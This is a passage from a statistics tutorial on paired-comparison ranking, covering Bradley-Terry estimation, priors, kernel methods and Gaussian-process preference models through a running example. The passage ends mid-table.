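Rank Centrality always produces a solution, which Negahban and colleagues count as an advantage, but that solution would be useless in the running example. D has never lost, so the walker can never leave once it reaches D. D's long-run fraction is therefore 1, and those of A, B and C are all 0. Maximum likelihood also fails for D, but it still estimates the score differences among the other three.

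### Speed on larger data

Newman simulated 1,000 players and 50,000 games and counted the passes until every player's chance of beating an average opponent was within one millionth of its final value. Zermelo's method took 1,270 passes on average, and Newman's took 12. The advantage was smaller on real data. Zermelo's method took 911 passes and Newman's took 22 on 247,531 judgments of which of two photographed people looked older, and they took 49 and 15 on plays in a season of American football. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to rankings of more than two items at a time and finds speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

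Fang and colleagues add gradient ascent to the race, using four sets of data:

- a simulation with 1,000 items and about 16,500 comparisons spread evenly
- 125,137 professional tennis matches among 1,103 men
- 10,148 contests among 52 vervet monkeys
- 676,699 answers by students to algebra problems, with students and problems together making up 886 items

Newman's method, updating the scores in turn, needed the fewest passes on all four data sets. Zermelo's method was also much faster than gradient ascent on the three real data sets, but gradient ascent was fairly competitive on the simulated one.

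The structure of the data explains much of this pattern. In the tennis data, players from different eras seldom met, so it takes many gradient steps for results in one era to affect scores in another. In the algebra data, some items have far more comparisons than others. Gradient steps use the same step size for every item, and a step small enough not to overshoot for the item with the most comparisons is tiny for the rest. Newman's and Zermelo's methods in effect give each item its own step size.

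### Priors and penalties

D has no finite maximum likelihood score for any of these algorithms to find, so it needs a prior. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² subtracts u_i²/(2τ²) from the log-likelihood for each item, and the estimating equation becomes

observed wins − expected wins = u_i / τ²

An item now needs more wins than the model predicts to have a positive score, so the prior pulls every score towards zero. The resulting scores are the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. The same estimate can be described without a prior, as maximising the log-likelihood minus a *ridge penalty* of λ times the sum of the squared scores. A prior variance of 1 corresponds to λ = 1/2.

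If D's single win had come against an opponent with a fixed score of 0, then with unit variance D's score u would satisfy 1 − P = u, where P is the probability that D wins. The solution is u = 0.40, which gives P = 0.60, so one win raises D's chance of winning from 50% to 60% rather than to certainty.

In the running example, D's opponent was C, whose score is also uncertain. Fitting all the items together with the same prior gives 0.55 for A, −0.21 for B, −0.63 for C and 0.29 for D. D now has a 71% chance against C and a 43% chance against A, instead of being certain to beat both. The drawback is that the prior also shrinks A's lead over C from 1.33 to 1.17, although the data alone were enough to determine that lead. E, which has no comparisons, stays at exactly 0.

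A prior can also take the form of invented results. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving each item one extra win and one extra loss against an opponent with a score of 0. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, calls this opponent a phantom player and gives each item ρ wins and ρ losses against it, where the analyst chooses ρ and it need not be a whole number. Every item has then both beaten and lost to the phantom player, so Ford's condition holds whatever the real results are. The phantom player's fixed score also sets the zero of the scale.

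For scores near zero, a phantom player with weight ρ acts like a ridge penalty with λ = ρ/4, so a weight of 2 gives scores close to those from the unit-variance Gaussian prior. With that weight, D's one win against an opponent at 0 becomes three wins in five games, for a score of 0.41. The two priors differ more for extreme records. After twenty straight wins against that opponent, the score is 2.40 with the phantom player and 2.13 with the Gaussian prior, because the Gaussian penalty grows faster far from zero.

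Glickman also considers adding δ wins and δ losses between every pair of real items. This links all the items and keeps the estimates finite, but it constrains only the differences between scores, so the analyst still has to choose where zero lies on the scale.

Gamma priors apply to strengths instead of scores. If each strength has a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, Zermelo's update changes only slightly:

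γ_i = (a − 1 + w_i) / (b + sum over j of n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j))

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives back the original. The shape acts like a − 1 extra wins, and it has to exceed 1 to keep a winless item's strength above zero. The convenience has a price, since a gamma prior treats wins and losses differently. With a = 2 and b = 1, one win against an opponent of strength 1 raises a score from 0 to 0.35, but one loss lowers it to −0.48. (The peak of the posterior also depends on whether one maximizes over strengths or over scores, and this update does the former.)

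| Prior | Score after one win against an opponent at 0 | Chance of winning again |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 100% |
| Gamma on the strength, a = 2, b = 1 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Gaussian on the score, variance 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| One extra win and one extra loss | 0.69 | 67% |

To choose the prior's strength when data are scarce, Glickman proposes asking how likely one unknown competitor would be to beat another again after a single win. If the answer is q, the prior adds (1 − q)/(2q − 1) invented wins and the same number of invented losses for that pair. An answer of 60% gives 2 of each, and 99% gives about 0.01 of each.

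With more data, cross-validation can choose the strength of the prior. The analyst hides some of the comparisons, fits the rest with several prior strengths, and keeps the one that gives the hidden results the highest likelihood. Glickman did this for all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball regular season. Each team plays 162 games and the ordinary estimates are finite, but cross-validation still chose 40 phantom wins and 40 phantom losses per team. This cut the probability that Milwaukee, the strongest team, would beat Colorado, the weakest, from 80% to 71%, and barely changed the order of the teams. The corresponding Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so the unit-variance prior used for D would hardly have changed the baseball estimates.

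A weak prior can also slow the fit. On 10,382 interactions among 15 captive wolves, Newman's method took 145 passes without a prior and about 2,200 with a prior that added one win and one loss per wolf. This is probably because only those few added results determine the overall level of the scores, so the level settles long after the differences between scores do.

### When counting wins is enough

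The simplest alternative to fitting a Bradley-Terry model is to rank items by the number or share of comparisons they won. If every pair has been compared equally often, both methods give the same order. An item with a higher fitted score has a better chance against every common opponent, so it has more expected wins, and in the fitted model each item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Win shares give the same order as the fitted scores, but they exaggerate the gap between A and C. A won 75% of its comparisons and C won 30%. Using the log-odds of these shares as scores would give A an 88% chance of beating C, compared with the fitted 79%. The gap is too large because no item is compared with itself, so A's opponents were weaker on average than C's.

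Counting wins can misrank items that face different opponents. Suppose X meets only A and wins 4 times out of 10, while Y meets only C and wins 6 out of 10. Counting wins puts Y first. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for A being much stronger than C. Although X and Y never met, it scores X 0.52 higher than Y, which gives X a 63% chance of beating Y.

Results from language models used as judges support this reasoning. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that Liusie and colleagues compared win shares with Bradley-Terry scores in 2024. The two performed almost identically when the judge had compared every pair. When it had compared only some of the pairs, Bradley-Terry did slightly better for several judges. Xiong and colleagues chose Bradley-Terry for ranking hundreds of examination questions by difficulty, where comparing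 every pair would have been expensive.

How much fitting helps therefore depends on which pairs are compared. If the pairs are chosen at random, most items face a similar mix of opponents, and counting wins does almost as well. The gain from fitting should be larger in tournaments that match winners with winners, or when an adaptive method chooses close pairs, because each item's win share then drifts towards one half whatever its strength. Fang and colleagues note that counting takes little compute and is robust. For example, it doesn't need the logistic link to be right.

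### How many comparisons large collections need

Each new item adds an unknown strength, so the usual theory for a fixed number of parameters doesn't apply as the number of items n grows. Most results assume that pairs are chosen at random and that the range of strengths stays bounded. Negahban and colleagues show that Rank Centrality can then recover the strengths to any desired accuracy from somewhat more than n log n comparisons. With many fewer, some items would probably have no comparisons, and no method could rank them. For 1,000 items, n log n is about 6,900, while there are 499,500 possible pairs. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so n log n describes how the requirement grows but doesn't give the number of comparisons to plan for.

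Fang and colleagues survey the corresponding results for maximum likelihood. The method can control the largest error among the scores, not just the average, when each item is compared with on the order of log n others, which is also about how many a random comparison graph needs to be connected. When the comparisons are not chosen at random, the error depends on how well connected the graph is. A bottleneck like the one between eras of tennis players makes scores on opposite sides hard to compare, even when every player has many matches.

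In the simulations by Negahban and colleagues, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had nearly the same error. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, prove that when the schedule is random, both methods identify the best K items with the fewest comparisons possible, up to a constant factor. Later work by Chen, Gao and Zhang, which Fang and colleagues cite, shows that this constant is smaller for maximum likelihood. A spectral method can close this gap with a second step that reweights the comparisons using the first step's estimates. It then matches the large-sample precision of maximum likelihood, even on many non-random schedules.

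## Score uncompared items from their features with kernels

E has no comparisons, but its feature value of 1.5 lies halfway between A's 2 and B's 1. A model that computes scores from features can learn a rule from the thirty comparisons among A, B and C and then apply it to E. (D has no feature value, so its win over C plays no part here.)

Features can be measurements, or numbers that a program extracts from text or images. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) describes each of 275 restaurants with 32 numbers that a language model computed from the restaurant's reviews.

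### A straight line

The simplest rule makes an item's score proportional to its feature, u_i = w x_i. The chance that i beats j then depends on w(x_i − x_j), so we can fit w by logistic regression on the feature difference, without an intercept. The score needs no constant term because it would cancel in the difference. With several features, each gets its own column and weight.

In the running example, the maximum likelihood weight is 0.66. E's score is therefore 0.33 below A's and 0.33 above B's, and E has a 73% chance of beating C.

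A straight line is often too rigid. It gives A the same chance against B as B has against C, 66%, although the judges chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60%. It cannot represent a preference for medium sweetness over too little or too much. It also gives near-certain predictions far from the data. An item with a feature value of 10 would have a 99.5% chance of beating A, though no judge has seen an item above 2.

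### A function built from a kernel

A covariance kernel offers a much larger choice of functions. For a fixed item z, the Gaussian kernel k(x, z) is a bump centred on z's feature value. Weighted sums of such bumps, with centres anywhere, form a space of functions called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. If f is the sum of α_m k(x, z_m), its squared norm is

‖f‖² = sum over all m and l of α_m α_l k(z_m, z_l)

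The norm is large for functions that swing widely over short distances. The space contains functions that fit almost any set of results, so the fit needs a penalty on the norm. It minimizes

sum over comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(f(winner) − f(loser)))) + λ‖f‖²

The first part is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. This method is *kernel logistic regression*. If the kernel is 1 for an item with itself and 0 for two different items, the penalty becomes the ridge penalty on free scores. (With λ = 1/2, the solution is also the MAP estimate for a Gaussian process with covariance k, which the next section develops.)

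### The representer theorem

The minimization runs over infinitely many functions, but the *representer theorem* reduces it to one unknown weight per compared item:

f(x) = sum over compared items i of β_i k(x, x_i)

The proof is short.

1. Split any candidate f into a weighted sum of the bumps at the compared items and a remainder orthogonal to all of them.
2. In this space, the value of a function at x_i equals its inner product with the bump at x_i. The remainder is therefore zero at every compared item and doesn't affect the fit to the comparisons.
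3. The squared norm of f is the sum of the squared norms of the two parts, so a remainder can only raise the penalty.
4. The best f has no remainder.

Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the representer theorem for squared errors around 1970. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended it to other losses and to any penalty that increases with the norm.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, with λ = 1/2, each weight β_i equals item i's observed wins minus its expected wins. Chu and Ghahramani derive the corresponding formula for the normal link.

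### E gets a score

The fit below uses the Gaussian kernel with unit variance, a length-scale of 1 and λ = 1/2. The *length-scale* ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades, and it replaces the earlier κ, which equals 1/ℓ².

| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed wins | 15 | 9 | 6 | none |
| Expected wins | 14.17 | 9.38 | 6.45 | none |
| Weight | 0.83 | −0.38 | −0.45 | none |
| Score | 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.57 | 0.25 |

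E's score comes from its similarity to the other three: 0.88 × 0.83 − 0.88 × 0.38 − 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.25. The model gives E a 43% chance of beating A, 60% for B and 69% for C.

The penalty reduces A's lead over C from 1.33 to 1.11. At the maximum likelihood scores, observed and expected wins are equal, so all the weights would be zero and the function would be flat. The fitted scores can therefore differ only if there is a gap between observed and expected wins. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the same weights would be a much smaller share of the wins, and the lead would be 1.30.

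The shrinkage is also uneven. A's lead over B falls from 0.89 to 0.69, while B's lead over C falls only from 0.44 to 0.42. The kernel favours smooth functions, so it pulls the two leads towards each other as well as towards zero.

The scores of A, B and C sum to −0.18 because the penalty now determines where zero lies. Among functions with the same score differences, the fitted one has the smallest norm. Far from the compared items, every bump fades and the score returns to zero. An item with a feature value of 10 would therefore rank between A and B. This prediction is more cautious than the straight line's, but no better supported by evidence.

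### The difference kernel

The same model also has a form that works directly with pairs. Let h(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) be the lead of a over b. If k gives the covariances of the scores, the covariance of two leads follows by multiplying out:

cov(f(a) − f(b), f(c) − f(d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

The right-hand side is the *difference kernel*, a measure of similarity between two pairs of items. In the example, the pair (A, B) has a similarity of 0.79 with itself, 0.47 with (E, C) and 0.08 with (B, C). So a win for A over B raises E's predicted lead over C but hardly changes B's predicted lead over C. Swapping the items in one pair reverses the kernel's sign, so the predicted chances of A beating B and of B beating A always sum to one.

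With this kernel, preference learning becomes ordinary binary classification. Each comparison is one training example, described by its two items and labelled by whether the first one won. Any kernel classifier works if it has no intercept, because an intercept would favour whichever item is listed first. In *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues use this equivalence to apply existing methods for Gaussian-process classification, with the normal link, and to build a model for many users. They note that the same kernel arises in large-margin classification. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) applies a difference kernel to preferences between whole sequences of actions.

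*Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause) proves that h has the same norm as f under a condition that removes the arbitrary constant from f. The item form and the pair form then have the same solution.

Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues both print the penalty for the pair form, after applying the representer theorem, as the sum of the squared weights. The function's norm also involves the kernel, as in the formula above, so the penalty is worth checking before implementing the pair form from these papers. In the running example, penalising the squared weights of the thirty comparisons would barely shrink A's lead over C, leaving it at 1.32 instead of the 1.11 obtained by penalising the norm.

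### Items or pairs

The item form has one unknown weight per compared item, and the pair form has one per distinct pair. Standard algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Chu and Ghahramani chose the item form for this reason. The method of Houlsby and colleagues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pairs unless they use an approximation. For 100 items and all 4,950 pairs, the pair form takes roughly 120,000 times as long as the item form.

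The pair form is faster only when there are fewer comparisons than items. If 1,000 comparisons involve 2,000 different items, the pair form has half as many unknowns and takes about an eighth of the time. The pair form also has a numerical drawback. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so the matrix of similarities among these three pairs has no inverse. Software usually has to add a small number to the matrix's diagonal.

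### Ranking support vector machines

A *ranking support vector machine* keeps the kernel and the penalty but replaces the logistic loss with the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − (f(winner) − f(loser))). This loss falls to zero when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 1 and stays at zero for larger gaps.

Both losses are meant to put the items in the right order, but only the logistic loss gives choice probabilities. *Pairwise Ranking with Gaussian Kernels* (Lei and Shi, 2023) shows that the ideal rule under the hinge loss is only a sign, which gives the more likely winner but not how likely the win is. The ideal rule under a squared loss, (1 − lead)², gives the difference between the two probabilities. The table gives the lead that minimizes each loss for a single pair, without a penalty.

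| Share of wins | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

With the same kernel and penalty as before, the hinge loss gives A a score of 0.50, B −0.50, C −0.60 and E 0. The order is right, but B leads C by only 0.10. Once A leads B by 1, the total hinge loss is the same for any lead of B over C between 0 and 1, so the penalty alone determines that lead. Under the logistic link, a lead of 0.10 would give B a 52% chance against C, but the judges chose B 60% of the time. The hinge loss is therefore adequate for ranking items but a poor choice when the size of the gaps matters.

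### Choosing the length-scale

E's score depends on the assumed length-scale of 1. The last column of the table reports a test on held-out comparisons.

| Length-scale | A | B | C | E | Chance that E beats C | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 64% | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.13 | −0.51 | 0.29 | 69% | 0.665 |
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.57 | 0.25 | 69% | 0.641 |
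| 2 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.53 | 0.16 | 67% | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 61% | 0.667 |

With a very short length-scale, even neighbouring items count as unrelated, so A, B and C get nearly the scores they would have under independent priors, and E's score falls back towards zero. With a very long length-scale, all the items are nearly identical under the kernel, so the prior heavily penalises differences between their scores and the scores shrink towards each other.

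The test uses the same cross-validation that chose the prior's strength earlier, but each round hides every comparison involving one item. The model then predicts the hidden results from that item's feature, and the loss is the average of −log(probability of the actual result) over all three items.

Hiding whole items matters because most comparisons hidden at random would involve pairs the model had already seen, and the test would then be a poor measure of how well the model scores items like E.

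Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every comparison would give a loss of 0.693, and predicting the observed shares exactly would give 0.595. A length-scale of 1 gives the lowest loss, but its advantage over 2 is far too small to be reliable with only thirty comparisons. The shortest and longest length-scales are clearly worse, but their losses are still below 0.693.

The penalty weight needs tuning together with the length-scale, because a longer length-scale with a weaker penalty can give gaps of the same size. Chu and Ghahramani tuned the support vector machine they compared with their own method by searching a coarse grid of 49 combinations of kernel width and penalty, then a finer grid of 81. With five-fold cross-validation, this took 650 fits for one data set. Their own method does not need the hidden comparisons, as the next section explains.

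### How fast kernel rankings improve

Lei and Shi prove how fast a kernel ranking approaches the best possible one. In their setting, n randomly drawn items each have features and a label, such as a grade, and the labels determine the order of every pair. The error is the extra chance of misordering two random items, compared with the best rule that uses only the features. For the squared loss, and ignoring logarithms, their bound on this error shrinks like

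n^(−α / (2(α + ρ)))

where α measures how smooth the ideal rule is, and ρ is the intrinsic dimension of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they really vary. With α = 2 and ρ = 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as many items. With ρ = 20, it takes about four million times as many. Twenty measured features that all depend on two underlying ones count as two, which is the encouraging part of the result. Clear-cut preferences help as well: if no pair is close to a toss-up, the factor of 16 falls to 4.

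To reach these rates, the length-scale has to shrink as the data grow. With α = ρ = 2, it should halve each time the number of items grows 256-fold, so a length-scale chosen on a small pilot study will eventually be too long.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the fit above because Lei and Shi study hinge and squared losses and assume that the order of every pair in the sample is known. Their kernel also allows cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which the difference kernel rules out.

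### Why large gaps are hard to learn

The logistic link is steep when two items have equal scores and nearly flat when their scores are far apart. Its slope is P(1 − P), where P is the favourite's chance of winning. This slope is also the information that one comparison provides about the gap between the two scores. The table gives the number of direct comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

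| Gap | Favourite wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1.33 | 79% | 24 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

At a score gap of 10, the favourite loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it loses, gaps of 10 and 15 fit the results about equally well, so the gap estimated by the kernel fit depends mostly on the penalty.

The same flatness appears in the theory of *preference bandits*, in which a program chooses each pair to compare and tries to find the best item quickly. Its *regret* is the total amount by which the chosen items fall short of the best one. Bounds on regret involve a constant κ, the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs. This κ is unrelated to the kernel's κ. For equal items 1/slope is 4, but if scores range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,028, as Kayal and colleagues point out. The bounds below omit constants and logarithms. In them, T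 is the number of comparisons and γ, the *maximum information gain*, measures how much T comparisons could reveal about the function.

| Work | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ² γ √T |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(γT), for large enough T |

The later method removes κ by comparing items that are nearly equal. In each round, it compares the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain, then drops the items that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining items have similar scores, so the comparisons fall where the link is steep. Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a near-best item takes as many comparisons as direct numerical ratings, up to constants and logarithms. They present this match as informal because the known lower limit for ratings assumes Gaussian noise, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. For the Gaussian kernel, halving the error takes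 about four times as many comparisons.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for much more general classes of functions. Its bound for kernels is γ√T + κγ³, where the constant κ multiplies only the second term, which for common kernels grows more slowly than the first. This bound is larger than √(γT), so the advantage of the result is its generality. In the paper's test with 30 items and 2,000 comparisons, its method and that of Kayal and colleagues had similar regret, and both did better than the method of Pásztor and colleagues.

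These guarantees all cover finding the best item. A program that meets them soon stops comparing weak items, so their scores can stay very uncertain. To measure a whole scale, it is better to compare neighbouring items all along it. If neighbours' scores are 1 apart, about 200 comparisons at each of ten steps estimate a gap of 10 as precisely as 88,000 direct comparisons between the two ends.

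## Fit a Gaussian-process preference model

The kernel fit gave E a score of 0.25 but no estimate of its uncertainty, and choosing the length-scale required holding out some of the comparisons. The model that Chu and Ghahramani published in 2005 treats the penalty as a prior distribution, so every score also gets a variance, and it has a criterion for choosing settings that uses all the comparisons.

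### The prior and the likelihood

Suppose the comparisons involve n different items with features x_1 to x_n, and write f for the list of their scores, f(x_1) to f(x_n). Before any comparisons, f has a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its covariance matrix is Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the kernel value k(x_i, x_j). The density of f is proportional to

exp(−½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f)

where fᵀ is f written as a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. The running example keeps the Gaussian kernel with unit variance and a length-scale of 1.

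The likelihood is Thurstone's equal-noise model, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each score:

P(winner beats loser) = Φ(z), with z = (f(winner) − f(loser)) / (√2 σ)

A small σ describes a judge who almost never errs, and a very large σ describes one who tosses a coin.

Different sources of comparisons can have different values of σ. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tune an automated car's driving style from a passenger's choices between pairs of drives. To save the passenger some uncomfortable rides, they start with choices by a simulated judge built from recordings of human drivers. They give that judge a much larger σ, so the passenger's choices outweigh the judge's when the two disagree.

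### The most probable scores

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution of f, up to a constant. Its peak is the MAP estimate. Taking minus the logarithm turns the search for the peak into minimizing

S(f) = −(sum over comparisons of log Φ(z)) + ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

This is the penalised kernel fit in another notation. At the minimum, f = Σβ, where β holds the weights from the representer theorem. The second term becomes ½ βᵀΣβ, half the squared norm of the function, so the penalty weight λ is ½. With the logistic link in place of Φ, the minimum is exactly the fit already computed. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) had earlier combined a Gaussian-process prior with a logistic link to classify single items.

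Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. The matrix of its second derivatives is Σ⁻¹ + Λ, where Λ comes from the comparisons. For any list of numbers y, one per item,

yᵀ Λ y = sum over comparisons of w × (y_winner − y_loser)²

Each w is positive, so this sum is never negative. With the logistic link w is P(1 − P), the information that one comparison provides about a gap. The ten comparisons of A with B contribute 10 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 2.2. The whole matrix for the running example is

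| Λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| B | −2.2 | 4.6 | −2.4 |
| C | −1.9 | −2.4 | 4.3 |

### A Gaussian around the peak

If judges gave ratings with Gaussian noise, the posterior would be exactly Gaussian and a short formula would give its mean and covariance. Choices don't allow this, even when the analyst knows the kernel settings and σ, as *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out. Chu and Ghahramani therefore use the *Laplace approximation*. It replaces the log-posterior with a quadratic that has the same peak and the same curvature there, and the exponential of that quadratic is a Gaussian with

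mean f_MAP and covariance (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹

Strong curvature means that the fit gets worse quickly as the scores move away from the peak, so the variance is small.

The approximation has remained in use. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) prefers it to more sophisticated methods for its simplicity. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses it to match people to language models, and *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends it to the slope and curvature of the score function. However, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found that an alternative, expectation propagation, was more accurate.

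### Predict a new pair

For an item outside the data, let k be the list of its kernel values with the n compared items. Its score has

mean = kᵀβ

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ (Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ k

The mean is the same weighted sum of similarities as in the kernel fit. The variance is the prior variance minus a second term, which is the reduction in uncertainty from the comparisons. An item unlike anything in the data has a k close to zero, so it keeps nearly all its prior variance.

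The variance formula can't be computed as printed, because it uses the inverse of Λ, which doesn't exist. Each row of Λ sums to zero, since adding a constant to every score changes no choice probability. BoTorch, a Python library from Meta that implements the model, replaces (Σ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ with (I + ΛΣ)⁻¹Λ, where I is the identity matrix. The two expressions are equal when Λ has an inverse, and the second also works when it doesn't.

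For E, the comparisons remove 0.29 from a prior variance of 1. The remaining 0.71 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.84, which looks hopeless next to a score of 0.25. But choices depend on the lead of one item over another, and the variance of a lead also involves the covariance of the two scores:

variance of the lead of r over s = V_rr + V_ss − 2V_rs

Here V_rr and V_ss are the posterior variances and V_rs is the posterior covariance, which comes from the same formula with a different k on each side. E and B have nearly the same variance, and their covariance is nearly as large, so E's lead of 0.40 over B has a standard deviation of only 0.25. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard deviation of 1.20.

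The last step is to turn an uncertain lead into a choice probability. With the normal link this is easy. The difference that the judge perceives is the lead plus two noises, all of them Gaussian, so their variances add:

P(r beats s) = Φ((mean of r − mean of s) / √(2σ² + variance of the lead))

The logistic link has no such formula, so the probabilities below average the logistic curve over the Gaussian distribution of the lead.

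| Opponent | E's lead | Standard deviation | Probability that E's score is higher | Probability that E wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.29 | 0.30 | 17% | 43% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 95% | 60% |
| C | 0.82 | 0.51 | 94% | 68% |

The last two columns show different probabilities. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that E has a higher score than B, but a judge would choose E only 60% of the time, because the lead is small compared with the noise in a judgment. More comparisons would move the 95% towards 0 or 100%, but would only make the 60% a more accurate estimate of how often a judge would choose E.

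Averaging over the uncertainty hardly changes these predictions. It lowers E's chance of beating C from 69% to 68%. It matters more when data are scarce. If an item's lead is 2 with a standard deviation of 2, averaging lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 78%.

### The prior fixes the level

The standard deviation of 0.84 for E is large because the comparisons contain no direct evidence about the overall level of the scores. Before the data, the average score of A, B and C has a standard deviation of 0.80. After thirty comparisons it is still 0.77, and an unlimited number of comparisons among the three would only bring it down to 0.75. (It falls at all because the kernel makes some combinations of level and differences more likely than others.)

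These numbers are largely arbitrary. Adding 10 to every kernel value would raise the standard deviation of E's score to 3.3 without changing any lead, any lead's standard deviation or any choice probability. The prior mean is also arbitrary, and BoTorch does not fit it. Error bars on single scores are therefore misleading. It is better to report differences from a chosen item or from the average, with standard deviations computed from the full covariance matrix.

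### Only the ratio of signal to noise matters

The scores enter the likelihood only as (f(winner) − f(loser)) / (√2 σ). Doubling all the scores and σ together leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data can determine the size of the scores only relative to the noise. Chu and Ghahramani remove this freedom by giving the kernel unit variance and learning σ. BoTorch instead sets σ to 1 and learns the kernel's variance. A unit-variance kernel with σ = 0.5 is the same model as a kernel of variance 4 with σ = 1.

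The choice does affect how to read the output. In Chu and Ghahramani's version, a lead of 1 means a 92% chance of winning if σ is 0.5, but only 64% if σ is 2. Dividing each lead by its own fit's √2 σ makes leads from different fits comparable. In the running example, the logistic link fixes the noise at roughly the equivalent of σ = 1.2.

### Choose the settings by evidence

The kernel width κ and the noise σ are *hyperparameters*, settings that govern the prior and likelihood instead of describing a particular item. Chu and Ghahramani collect them under the symbol θ and choose the values that maximize the *evidence*, P(D | θ), where D stands for the comparisons. The evidence is the probability of the observed choices averaged over all the score functions that the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation it has an explicit formula:

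P(D | θ) ≈ exp(−S(f_MAP)) / √|I + ΣΛ|

The vertical bars denote a determinant. The numerator is high when the best scores explain the choices well without being too improbable under the prior. The denominator measures how much the comparisons have narrowed the range of plausible scores. It penalizes a flexible prior because such a prior spreads its probability over many possible results, most of which did not occur.

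The table applies the formula to the running example with a unit-variance kernel. The numerator and the evidence are both relative to a model in which the two items in each pair are equally likely to be chosen.

| Length-scale | Numerator | Denominator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

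Short length-scales fit best, but they also incur the largest penalty for flexibility, so the evidence peaks at a length-scale of about 2. Hiding whole items had slightly favoured 1. These results don't really conflict, because thirty comparisons are too few to separate 1 from 2 by either test. The evidence for the two differs by a factor of only 1.3.

The evidence can also be used to assess the signal-to-noise ratio. At a length-scale of 2, halving the prior standard deviation of the scores lowers the evidence from 3.9 to 2.4, and doubling it lowers the evidence to 3.3, so a ratio near the original is reasonable.

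With more hyperparameters, trying every combination takes too long. Chu and Ghahramani derive the gradient of the log-evidence and use it to search for the maximum, working with log σ and log κ so that σ and κ stay positive. Although finding the scores is a convex problem, finding the hyperparameters may not be, so the search can stop at a local maximum. Chu and Ghahramani usually started from σ = 1 and κ = 1/d, where d is the number of features, and advise trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence.

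Using only the best setting of θ ignores the uncertainty about θ. With a length-scale of 2 instead of 1, E's lead over B changes from 0.40 to 0.26 and its standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.14. Both fits give E a high probability of being ahead, but they differ in how uncertain the size of the lead is. A full Bayesian analysis would average over θ, but Chu and Ghahramani judged that the computation might be prohibitive.

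### A length-scale for each feature

A single κ assumes that all features matter equally once they are on a common scale. Chu and Ghahramani also try a kernel with a separate κ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ × sum over features l of κ_l (x_l − x′_l)²)

If κ_l is close to zero, feature l has almost no effect on the score. Maximizing the evidence can therefore switch off useless features, which is called *automatic relevance determination*. A small κ_l corresponds to a long length-scale, and the shorter the length-scale, the more quickly the score responds to the feature. The drawback is that the model has d + 1 hyperparameters instead of two.

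### What the 2005 experiments found

Chu and Ghahramani compared their model with a support vector machine on five standard datasets. For each dataset, they drew training pairs at random, tested on 20,000 other pairs, and repeated this 20 times. The last three columns show the average percentage of test pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | Gaussian process, one width | Gaussian process, a width per feature |
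|---|---|---|---|---|---|
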